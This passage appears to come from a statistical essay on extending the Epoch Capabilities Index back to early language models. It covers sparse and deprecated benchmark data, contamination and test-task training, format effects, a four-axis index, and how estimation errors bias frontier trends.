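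Where a model has several scores on the same benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This favours models that people tested often. If a model's score varies between settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of three results will on average be about 2.5 points higher than a single result. GPT-3, with three published settings for most tests, would benefit more than an obscure model with one.

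Sometimes users of an index cannot tell where a score came from. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, marks some scores in its Intelligence Index, especially for older models, as estimates that await an independent evaluation. It is unclear how the company makes these estimates, and the data that analysts download do not clearly label them. One analyst who used the index to study AI progress left these scores in. A reader objected that the early part of the trend lines therefore came from an unknown source. The analyst agreed that this might matter, but said that the scores looked reasonable and that the results were similar for data from July 2024 onwards. That check supports the analyst's conclusion about recent trends, but it excludes the older scores, so it can't help anyone who wants to extend a series backwards.

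### Could HELM fill the gap?

The most systematic attempt to test early models was HELM, a Stanford project that Liang and colleagues described in 2022. They chose 16 core tests, called scenarios, and found that 30 prominent models had already been tested on an average of 17.9% of them, or about three per model, even counting results from any later paper and under any conditions. They then ran the models themselves, giving each one the same prompts with five examples. This raised coverage to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

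The HELM results are easier to compare than the developers' own because every model was tested under the same conditions. Liang and colleagues found that changing the details of a few-shot prompt could move one model's accuracy on one test from 30% to 80%. Standard prompts may still suit some models better than others, but they stop each developer from choosing the prompt that suits its own model.

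At 96% coverage, HELM's 30 models and 16 core tests give about 460 scores, more than four times the number of early scores available to Ho and colleagues. But *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) lists only three of the thirteen legacy benchmarks among the core tests: MMLU, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. So HELM could contribute at most 90 core scores on benchmarks already in the index. These would nearly double the early data if none were duplicates, but Epoch's rule requires at least four scores per model, so an early model with only these three would need at least one more usable score from another source.

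Epoch could get around this by adding more of HELM's tests to the index, but it would then need scores on those tests from models that already have an ECI value. HELM may have some of these scores, since its organisers kept adding models. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* uses 37 models from one HELM version and 7 new ones from the next.

HELM also omitted some frontier models. It covered GPT-3 and OPT-175B but not Gopher or PaLM, which Liang and colleagues expected to be quite accurate. A series built mainly from HELM could underestimate the best models of 2021 and 2022, and so overestimate later progress.

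### Which early models can researchers still run?

Researchers can rerun any model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. These include GPT-2, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and BigScience's BLOOM, the last two of which HELM tested. Zhang and colleagues at Meta released OPT in eight sizes of up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest version, OPT-175B, to researchers on request. Each size could have its own entry in the series, as the LLaMA models do. Someone with access to OPT-175B could run it on GSM8K, which didn't exist when OpenAI tested GPT-3. Since OPT-175B and GPT-3 performed similarly on many tasks, the result would give a rough idea of how GPT-3 might have done.

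GPT-3 is no longer available. OpenAI never released its weights and offered it only through an API. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Microsoft offered its own copies for a few months longer, and its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists their retirement date as 14 June 2024. OpenAI named davinci-002 as the replacement for the original GPT-3, but it is a different model, so its scores could not substitute for GPT-3's.

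The problem now extends to later models that an extended series would rely on. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | Shutdown date | Role in an extended series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci and text-davinci-001) | 4 January 2024 | Early model |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 26 March 2026 | Possible bridge |
| davinci-002 | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's replacement for GPT-3 |
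| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23 October 2026 | Possible bridge |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 December 2026 | Anchor of the ECI |

The two versions of GPT-4 are among the five models that link GSM8K directly to OTIS Mock AIME. Once OpenAI shuts them down, outside researchers cannot correct a doubtful score or test them on an intermediate benchmark. Losing GPT-5 would not change the ECI's scale, but researchers could no longer test one of its two anchor models on new benchmarks. However, OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown date.

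Anyone who uses the surviving GPT-3 scores has to check which version each score belongs to. OpenAI lists davinci as a base model and text-davinci-001 as an InstructGPT model, one of a series it trained further to follow instructions. Ho and colleagues' capability estimate of 1.01 for GPT-3 is for text-davinci-001, whereas the scores from 2020 predate that version. An extended index should treat davinci and text-davinci-001 as two models.

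Google never released the weights of Gopher and PaLM, so outsiders have only the published results. Slightly more is available for GPT-3, because Liang and colleagues released every prompt they used and every answer they received. Researchers can still regrade those answers or analyse them question by question, but they can't test GPT-3 on new questions.

### Running more models on the old tests

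Researchers could also improve the link between older and newer models by running newer models on legacy benchmarks, but they seldom do. Epoch relies on developers for scores on all thirteen, and developers gain little by reporting results on tests that every leading model has nearly solved.

It would be more useful to run the old benchmarks on small open-weight models from 2023 to 2025 than on the best models, which would score near the ceiling. Suitable models would score between about 50% and 90% on the old benchmarks and also have informative scores on newer ones. The same researchers could run OPT, GPT-NeoX and GPT-2 with identical prompts, which would avoid the uncertainty about settings in the published scores.

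The cost seems manageable. Liang and colleagues paid $38,001 for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones to run all of HELM, which included 26 tests beyond the core 16. At an assumed $2 an hour, the GPU time would cost $39,000. Running thirteen benchmarks on a dozen or two mostly small models should cost considerably less.

The researchers would have to decide how to collect the answers, though. On multiple-choice tests, OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the possible answers, usually averaged over the length of each answer, instead of asking it to write its choice. On ARC and OpenBookQA, OpenAI adjusted the probabilities differently because that gave better results on practice questions. Open-weight models allow this kind of scoring, but a commercial interface may return only text. Differences between GPT-3's published scores and scores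 from a newer model's written answers could therefore be partly due to the scoring method.

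## Do old benchmarks measure the same thing in early and current models?

A benchmark can link an early model to a current one only if it is equally hard for every model. If developers have learned to prepare models for a particular test, a newer model will score higher on it than an early model with the same general capability, and the fit will overstate progress.

In the invented example of a link, the bridge model scored 85% on the legacy test, which put it 17.3 points above that test's difficulty. If preparation had raised its score from 80% to 85%, its true position would be 13.9 points above the test's difficulty, and the true gap between the early and current models would be 48 points instead of the estimated 51.6. The estimate would place the early model too low on the ECI and overstate past progress.

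Preparation does no harm if the linked models had equal amounts of it, because it only makes the test look easier. If preparation raised the bridge model's score on the newer test from 12% to 15%, and the current model had no such help, the gap would be 2.6 points too small, which would cancel most of the first error. So the series exaggerates past progress if bridge models had much more help than early models on legacy tests, but no similar advantage over current models on newer tests.

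### Test questions in the training data

The simplest help a model can have on an old benchmark is to have seen the questions in training. Developers train language models on text from the web, where the old benchmarks have been available for years. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, summarises earlier findings on how questions reach the training data. A model may train on the questions themselves, on paraphrases that filters for exact matches miss, or on other datasets derived from the benchmark.

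Some of these tests are less likely to have been in early models' training data. GPT-3 is older than MMLU and GSM8K, so it can't have been trained on either, although some of MMLU's exam questions may already have been online. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are older than GPT-3, so early and later models probably differ less in their exposure to those two.

If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets a share p of the other questions right, its score is m + (1 − m) × p. A bridge model that would score 80% without memorisation would have to memorise a quarter of the test to reach 85%. That is a lot, but developers still check for memorisation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 new training tasks with 3,251 test problems, some of them from GSM8K, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and problems with a similar meaning. Such a check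 covers only the new tasks, not the text the underlying model had already been trained on.

### Training on the type of task

A model can also get better at a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. They argue that it distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating.

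They tested 56 base models (models without further training to follow instructions or chat), which ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. More computing power raises scores whatever the date, so they fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

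Here C is the computing power used in training and r is the score from random guessing. Models start to beat guessing when log C reaches c, then improve at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises from two public collections for GSM8K. Afterwards, the old and new models were within half a percentage point of each other on both tests, and neither difference was statistically significant.

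The extra training might have suited the older models better. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues picked the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The difference only moved from half a point in the older models' favour to half a point in the newer models' favour. In another experiment, they gave the extra training to older models only. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, similar to the real gaps between old and new models. Giving both groups more of the same training removed these gaps too.

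Preparation also varies between developers. Before the equal training, models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. The equal training removed that lead too. On GSM8K, it moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56. Two bridge models from the same year could therefore be biased by quite different amounts.

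### What this means for models from before 2023

Only nine of the study's 56 models date from before 2023: GPT-J and eight sizes of Pythia, all from EleutherAI. The study leaves out GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT and PaLM, and most of its "older" models are from 2023. Applying its numbers to early models is therefore an extrapolation, although early developers probably did even less to prepare their models for these tests.

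In the ordinary test, no Pythia model did better than guessing on MMLU. After the equal training, the Pythia models' scores followed much the same trend line with computing power as those of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. A fit that used the raw MMLU scores would therefore place Pythia far too low, and testing it on more questions in the same format would not correct this.

If the slope is 0.1 and scores are near the middle of the range, the newer models' lead on MMLU corresponds to a bias of roughly 4 capability points after the correction for guessing, or about three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Their lead on GSM8K corresponds to roughly 8 points, or about seven months. A joint fit should be less biased, because it also uses tests that depend less on preparation.

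Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far newer models had improved on the best earlier scores at each level of computing power. On MMLU, this improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size after the models received equal training. This does not mean that most progress in AI is an illusion, because the comparison excludes gains from developers using far more computing power over time. A capability time series includes those gains, and the adjustment does not remove them.

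Some of the bias cancels out, because newer models also have an advantage on newer tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models led on five harder benchmarks before the models received equal training. Afterward, the lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, even though Hugging Face, which runs a public leaderboard of open models, had considered both free of contamination. On BIG-Bench Hard, the lead fell by 40%, to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. Significant leads remained on MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with ten answer options, and MATH Level 5.

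The remaining leads might reflect real improvement, or the extra training might have been a poor match for those tests. There is some evidence of a poor match on MMLU Pro. Most of the practice questions had four options, and when the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options as well, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

Equal training could also improve an extended index. Since only differences in task training matter, researchers could fine-tune OPT, Pythia and a set of open-weight bridge models on the same task data, then link them through the adjusted scores. Fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 H100 hours, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. But outsiders can't do this for GPT-3 or PaLM, and the adjusted scores would measure what a model can do after fine-tuning, which is not quite what the ECI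 measures now.

### Multiple choice, text completion and reasoning

The format of the questions explains much of the newer models' lead. The usual form of MMLU lists four answers and asks the model to choose a letter. HellaSwag and ARC usually take the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three benchmarks both ways:

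| Benchmark | Gap between old and new models, multiple choice | Gap, text completion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.8 points | 0.8 points |
| ARC | 12.0 points | 0.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 1.2 points |

None of the gaps in the text-completion column was statistically significant. The equal training also reduced the multiple-choice gaps to 1.4 points on ARC and 0.9 points on HellaSwag. These results are hard to explain by memorisation, because newer models that had simply learned HellaSwag's answers should also have done better in its usual format. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

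Models also seem to learn these formats at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed one model through its training and found that it typically needed 70,000 steps to recall a fact by completing a sentence, 99,000 to pick it out in a multiple-choice question, and many more to judge whether a statement was true. An early model can therefore score poorly on MMLU even if it could recall the relevant facts in another format.

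This makes HellaSwag and ARC better than MMLU for linking early and current models, as long as evaluators score every model by text completion, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results with 36 models trained to follow instructions or chat, so chat training doesn't remove the newer models' advantage.

Step-by-step reasoning is harder to classify as a difference in the test or in the model. GSM8K problems take several steps, and they are easier for a model that writes those steps out than for one that must answer immediately. OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, before it was common to ask models to show their working. If an early model would also have done better with such a prompt, the difference is in the test, and the model's old score is too low. If the prompt would not have helped, the newer model has a skill that the early one lacked, and a capability index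 should count it. Researchers could settle this for OPT by testing it with and without such a prompt.

Changes in format can also bias the series in favor of early models. For example, comparing T5's fine-tuned HellaSwag score with a later bridge model's prompted score would place T5 too high. Early models in general would also be placed too high if chat training made bridge models worse at plain text completion.

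### The test for optimised benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem in their own data. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it. They estimated the models' capabilities twice, once from nine optimised-for benchmarks and once from ten others, and repeated the comparison with different benchmarks as the anchor. On average, the capability estimates from the optimised-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. That is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress at the rate they estimate.

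To see whether chance could explain this difference, they divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-values, meaning the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37. So they found no significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

This is mildly reassuring about recent scores, but it is weak evidence about legacy benchmarks because the test used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. Ho and colleagues left out older ones to keep the two groups similar in difficulty, since the benchmarks that developers did not optimise for were mostly recent and hard. The same test would be hard to run on old benchmarks. Every benchmark from before 2023 in their list counts as optimised-for except CommonsenseQA 2, a set of common-sense questions, so there is only one benchmark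 to compare the others with.

Another limitation is that the test checks whether developers' favourite benchmarks overstate the capability of recent models, whereas extending a series requires knowing whether a legacy benchmark is easier for a 2024 model than for an equally capable 2020 model. Training on a type of task can raise scores on every benchmark of that type, including those no developer reports. This could inflate scores on both groups of benchmarks by the same amount, and the test would then find no difference.

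### Can one number describe both generations?

Even with identical preparation and prompts, a link could be wrong because the old and new tests measure different skills. The ECI treats gains on HellaSwag and on a coding test as signs of the same underlying improvement. Suppose that between an early model and a bridge, the skill behind HellaSwag rose by 20 points and the skill behind coding rose by 10. A link through HellaSwag would put the models 20 points apart. If the gains were reversed, the same link would put them 10 points apart, so the error can go in either direction.

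Among models from 2023 onwards, a single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, Anthropic's recent Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Greg Burnham at Epoch analyzed mostly the same data and found a second dimension, on which Claude models stood out for strong coding and weak vision and mathematics.

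These differences are between models from roughly the same period. A larger difference between generations could go unnoticed, because few models from different generations have scores on the same tests.

### A version of the index with four skills

In summer 2026, a group of researchers extended the Bayesian form of the index to four skills. They also added nine groups of humans as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Humans find some puzzles very easy and specialist science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, which a single scale can't represent. Their equation is:

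expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ − d)

The values s₁ to s₄ are a test-taker's four skills, and the weights w₁ to w₄ show how much each skill counts on a given benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score from guessing. Because the equation adds the weighted skills together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each skill, or axis, after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most:

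| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other visual puzzles |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Biology and chemistry questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks such as software engineering and remote work |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, ARC, BoolQ and other old question-answering tests |

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. More expert groups of humans had to be at least as good as less expert ones on every skill, and each new model in a family was likely, though not certain, to improve on its predecessor.

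With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes, but four runs reached a second solution that fitted the scores equally well. This solution placed the human groups differently. On the Agentic Capabilities axis, it also moved nine small models from 2023 and 2024 down and nine older models from 2022 and 2023 up. The results for frontier models did not change, so the scores determined their positions fairly well. But some of the oldest models had two plausible positions, and the choice between them would affect how much progress the series shows.

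### Is "Legacy QA" a real skill?

Early models have few scores on anything except old question-answering tests, so a separate axis for those tests is a problem for extending the ECI. If the axis reflects a real skill, those scores may be weak evidence of the abilities that newer benchmarks measure.

Some evidence supports treating it as real. The four-axis fit predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis fit. The sum of the log probabilities it assigned to those scores was higher by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. The experiments on question format also show that a model can become much better at one way of answering without knowing more. The old tests could plausibly have rewarded abilities that later tests hardly use.

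But the better predictions support the four axes together, not Legacy QA in particular. Some of the improvement may come from fitting humans and AI models at the same time, which an index of AI models alone doesn't need to do. A three-axis fit predicted less well than the four-axis fit, but different runs kept different axes, so this result isn't evidence for Legacy QA in particular either.

Missing data could also produce such an axis. The eight benchmarks that define Legacy QA most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. No frontier model has a score on any of them. These benchmarks were therefore run on the same group of older models, probably with some of the same older testing methods, and anything peculiar to that group could look like a skill. A current model's position on the axis comes from the added assumptions, such as the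 expected improvement within a model family, so the researchers left the axis out of their forecasts. Their results place humans ahead of the best AI models on Legacy QA, which the researchers regard as an artefact of the missing scores.

One proposal is to run the legacy benchmarks on current frontier models. This would replace assumptions with measurements and reveal any legacy test on which current models do unexpectedly badly. However, it might not settle whether the skill they test is separate. If every frontier model scores 97% or 98%, one axis will fit the results about as well as four.

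Testing smaller models would give a clearer answer. Researchers could find old and new ones that perform equally well on science, coding and reasoning tests, then give them all HellaSwag, ARC and OpenBookQA with the same prompts and scoring. If the two generations also scored equally well on these older tests, Legacy QA would look like a product of missing data. A consistent difference would suggest either a separate skill or a remaining difference in preparation, and giving the models equal practice on the old format could rule out the latter. Without such results, an ECI value for GPT-3 would assume that progress on old question-answering tests matched progress on everything else.

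## What does sparse data do to the estimates for early models?

Sparse data makes each early model's position uncertain, and errors in those positions also affect the frontier and the trend line. The size of these errors depends partly on a benchmark's noise, the typical gap between a model's actual score and the score the equation predicts. A noise of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, is realistic. Ho and colleagues' S-curve missed by about that much, and Epoch AI uses the same figure as its Bayesian model's starting assumption for a typical benchmark.

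### How closely a few scores can place one model

With a noise of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, one score near 50% gives a capability estimate with a standard error, or typical mistake, of about 4 points. Independent mistakes partly cancel, so the standard error is divided by the square root of the number of scores. Four scores near 50% reduce it to about 2 points, which gives a 90% interval of about 3.3 points either way.

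The frontier rose by roughly 8 points a year until April 2024, when the pace increased by 90%, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. 3.3 points is five months of progress at 8 points a year, and less than three months at the more recent pace of 14 points a year.

The table gives the standard error, in capability points, for other cases. It uses Epoch's assumption that scores scatter less near 0% and 100%.

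| Expected score on every test | One score | Four scores | Eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20% or 80% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% or 90% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 5% or 95% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 2% or 98% | 14.3 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

GPT-3's eight usable scores on legacy benchmarks would give a standard error of about 1.5 points by this method. That is too low, mainly because the tests are not independent. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande all test common sense, ARC and OpenBookQA both contain school science questions, and OpenAI used similar prompting methods throughout. If half the variance of each error is common to all the tests, four scores near 50% give a standard error of 3.2 points, eight give 3.0, and no number of further tests would bring it below 2.8.

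Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding information.

The table also treats the difficulty and slope of each test as known, although the fit has to estimate them too. Epoch AI's model uses the same noise level for every AI model on a given benchmark. It therefore treats a GPT-3 score obtained in 2020 with an unusual prompt as being as reliable as a later model's score from a standard setup. As a result, GPT-3's interval would probably be too narrow.

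### The rules for leaving models out

Epoch AI has long required at least four scores per model, which it says keeps the estimates "stable and fair". Ho and colleagues used the same minimum and also tried a looser one. With the looser minimum, most capability estimates hardly changed, but more models came out much higher or lower than expected. Such outliers are easy to spot among dozens of similar models from 2024, but there are only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022 to compare an odd estimate with.

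Under the newer rule, four scores must lie between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing. On a test with four answer options, that means a raw score between 32.5% and 92.5%, and on one with two options, between 55% and 95%. GPT-3 passes easily, but a weaker early model can fail even if its developer tested it widely, as this invented example shows:

| Legacy benchmark | Raw score | Score after correction | Counts towards the four? |
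|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| PIQA | 62% | 24% | Yes |
| HellaSwag | 34% | 12% | Yes |
| OpenBookQA | 31% | 8% | No |
| WinoGrande | 53% | 6% | No |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 5% | No |
| ARC | 28% | 4% | No |
| MMLU | 26% | 1% | No |

This model had eight scores, twice as many as the older rule required, but the newer rule excludes it. If it had scored two percentage points higher on OpenBookQA, the newer rule would include it and all eight scores would enter the fit.

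The rule is a rough guide to precision because it ignores slope and noise. If every test in the example had a slope of 0.1 and a noise of 0.1, the excluded model's standard error would be 2.3 points, while a model with just four scores of 10% would qualify despite a standard error of 3.3 points. WinoGrande's slope in the paper converts to about 0.04 per ECI point, so if its noise is also 0.1, even a score of 50% places a model only to within about 10 points. That score would still count as much towards the minimum as one on a steeper test.

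There is good reason to be wary of estimates for models with many scores near 0%. Epoch models the scatter in scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before the fit. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises the treatment of 100% scores. The same problem arises with 0% scores, where it would affect early models.

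Suppose a model's expected score on a test, corrected for guessing, is either 10% or 2%. With a slope of 0.1, those two possibilities are 17 capability points apart. With a noise of 0.1, an observed score of 0.1% favours the lower possibility about 85 times as strongly as an observed score of 1% does. But on a four-option test, the raw scores behind those two observed scores differ by less than 0.7 percentage points. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions will typically score about 1.4 percentage points above or below 25%, so luck could have a large effect on its estimated capability.

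### Errors that grow with distance from the anchors

The gap between the ECI's two anchors determines the size of one point on the scale, so an error in that gap shifts a model's score in proportion to its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130. A 5% error shifts a score of 125 by 0.25 points, a score of 100 by 1.5 points and a score of 70 by 3 points.

Errors in the anchors' estimates also affect the zero of the scale. If the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each had an independent standard error of 1 point, fixing both models at their assigned scores would add an error of 0.7 points for a model halfway between them, 2.9 points for a model at 100, and 3.6 points for a model at 90. An early model could therefore have a wide interval even if its own scores were measured precisely.

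However, this kind of error stretches or shifts the whole scale, so it can't create or hide an acceleration. If progress after 2023 was twice as fast as before, it remains twice as fast with any choice of anchors. Ho and colleagues also found that changing the anchor benchmark usually altered their estimates very little. An error in the link between legacy and newer benchmarks is more serious because it can stretch only the early part of the series.

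### False records

Because the frontier contains only record-setting models, one overrated model can distort the series for a long time. Suppose a new model comes out every three months and each is 2 points better than the last, a pace of 8 points a year. The true capabilities are 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100. If the fit puts the second model at 99 and gets the others right, the frontier consists of 90, 99 and 100, and three models that set records are missing from it. The chart shows a gain of 9 points in three months and then 1 point over the next year, although progress was steady.

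Random errors also push the frontier up on average, because the highest estimate tends to belong to a model with an error in its favor. If five equally capable early models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest estimate will be 4.7 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 1 point, which might be true of well-tested recent models, it will be only 1.2 points too high. A series that joined the two periods would understate the progress between them by an average of 3.5 points.

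This bias grows with the number of models that could hold the record. With two early models instead of five, the estimated early frontier would be 2.3 points too high. Collecting scores for more early models without making the estimates more precise could therefore make the bias worse.

### How one early model can tilt the trend

Analysts usually measure the speed of progress by fitting a straight line to capability against release date. If every estimate has an independent error with the same variance s², the variance of the line's slope is:

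variance of slope = s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the release date of model i, t̄ is the average release date, and the slope is the rate of progress in points per year, not the slope of a benchmark. Early models have release dates far from the average, so including them makes the sum larger and the slope more precise. But errors in their capability estimates also affect the slope more. An error e in model i's capability changes the slope by e × (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

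If a straight line is fitted to twelve frontier models released at three-month intervals from mid-2023 to spring 2026, plus one early model from mid-2020, underestimating the early model's capability by 10 points makes the line steeper by 1.5 points a year. The same error in a model released near the average date would hardly change the slope. The error is also hard to see on the chart, because the early model pulls the line towards itself and ends up only about 3 points below it.

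Now suppose that the twelve later models have a standard error of 2 points and the early one has a standard error of 8:

| Method | Standard error of the slope, in points per year |
|---|---|
| Leave the early model out | 0.67 |
| Include it and assume that all errors are 2 points | 0.39 (reported), 1.24 (actual) |
| Include it and weight each model by its precision | 0.63 |

An analyst who ignores the difference in precision would nearly double the error by including the early model, but would think the estimate had greatly improved. Weighting the models correctly prevents this increase in error, but the early model then adds very little because it is so uncertain. It would add much more if better data reduced its standard error.

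A regression that treats the estimates as exact measurements has a similar problem. It calculates uncertainty only from how far the points lie from the line, and leaves out how uncertain each point was in the first fit. It also misses errors that several early models share. If their estimates all depend on one weak link, the points can lie close to a line that is in the wrong place.

The same issue arises with the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses those data and finds that four different shapes of trend fit equally well but lead to different forecasts. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a linear trend, and from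 July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one. The author concedes that these intervals are too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as known although METR had to estimate them.

Changes in speed are even harder to measure than the average speed. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it produced false positives in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

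### Pulling uncertain estimates towards a common value

Regularisation reduces extreme estimates by adding a penalty to the fit. Ho and colleagues used an L² penalty with a strength of 0.1, which grows with the square of a value's distance from a target. The target is normally zero, but they don't say where zero lay on the capability scale during the fit, and they shifted the scale afterwards.

The target matters most for models with little data. Suppose that an early model's true position is 85 on the ECI, the penalty's target is 120, and every test has a slope of 0.1. Converted to the paper's units, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance would have these effects:

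| The model's four scores | Estimate without penalty | Estimate with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 85 | 87 |
| All 5% | 85 | 96 |

In the second case, the model's estimate moves almost a third of the way to the target. A target near the middle of the scale would therefore make early models look too capable and past progress too slow. A target below the early models would have the opposite effect. Either way, the chart would look smoother than the data justify, because the least certain estimates would move the most.

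Ho and colleagues' error bars show how far one model's estimated capability has to move before the fit gets 5% worse. They therefore indicate which models have weak data, but they don't measure how probable any value is.

### What the Bayesian model changes

Epoch AI's Bayesian model puts flat priors on capabilities and difficulties, treating all values within a very wide range as equally likely. These priors don't pull the estimates for weak early models towards those for typical models, so having few scores widens an early model's interval instead. The priors on slopes and noise levels do pull benchmarks towards each other, which helps when a benchmark has few results.

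When most of a model's scores are near the floor, its interval is likely to be lopsided, because the data can rule out high capabilities much more easily than very low ones. Since Epoch publishes the mean of the range, a long tail of low values could pull the published figure below the most plausible one. The median would be less sensitive to that tail and worth showing alongside the mean for early models.

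Álvarez and Barry say the new method gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between models. The comparisons should be particularly useful for early models. Epoch AI finds that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the fit, so if a legacy benchmark turns out to be harder than expected, the capability estimates for the models tested on it will tend to rise together.

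Suppose two early models share a link with a standard error of 4 points, and each has a separate error of 2 points. Each model's position then has a standard error of 4.5 points. Treating the two published intervals as independent would give a standard error of 6.3 points for the difference between the models. The correct figure is 2.8, because the link's error affects both models equally and cancels out. The order of the two models may therefore be fairly certain even when neither has a precise ECI.

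The Bayesian method can't correct a wrong assumption, though. Its intervals don't account for differences in preparation or for the separate skills that old tests may have measured. Analysts should run the fit several times, since four of the ten runs in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reached a second solution.

### Assuming that newer models are better

One could also narrow the intervals by assuming that each model in a family is probably better than its predecessor. The four-axis index does this, but the ECI does not. Suppose the scores put GPT-2 at 95 with a standard error of 8 and GPT-3 at 105 with a standard error of 3. If we add a prior that GPT-3 is 15 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for GPT-2 falls to about 92 and its standard error shrinks to 4.7.

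The estimated gap between the two models grows from 10 points to 13.7, and the prior contributes about three-quarters of the weight behind that figure. This may be reasonable for someone who wants the best guess about GPT-2, but it's a poor way to measure how fast AI progressed between 2019 and 2020, because the answer is largely an assumption. A weaker prior that only made large declines unlikely would distort the estimate less but also add less precision.

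### Carrying the uncertainty into the trend

The Bayesian fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. An analyst can fit a trend line to each draw and report the spread of the results. Each draw contains the effects of errors in the anchors and shared links on all the models, so the spread reflects those errors. This is much better than fitting one line to the published averages.

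However, this method does not give the early models the right weight. In the example with one early model, the reported error would be about 1.24 points a year instead of 0.39. The larger figure is accurate, but leaving the model out would still give a smaller error. To reduce the error to 0.63, the analyst has to give less weight to uncertain models, either in a second step that accounts for correlations between models or by estimating the trend and the capabilities in a single fit.

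Picking the highest model in each draw increases the bias from false records, because it adds the draw's random variation to the error already in the estimates. For the five equally capable early models with errors of 4 points, the average frontier across the draws would be 6.6 points too high, compared with 4.7 for the published averages. Analysts could avoid much of this bias by choosing each period's leading models on other grounds, such as the computing power used in training, and fitting the trend to all of them.

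## What changes when early models are included, and is it better to leave them out?

Including early models makes long-run progress look slower and the acceleration of 2024 look smaller. Ho and colleagues start their main analysis in 2023, but in an appendix they put back about 100 earlier scores, some from as early as 2019, and run the analysis again:

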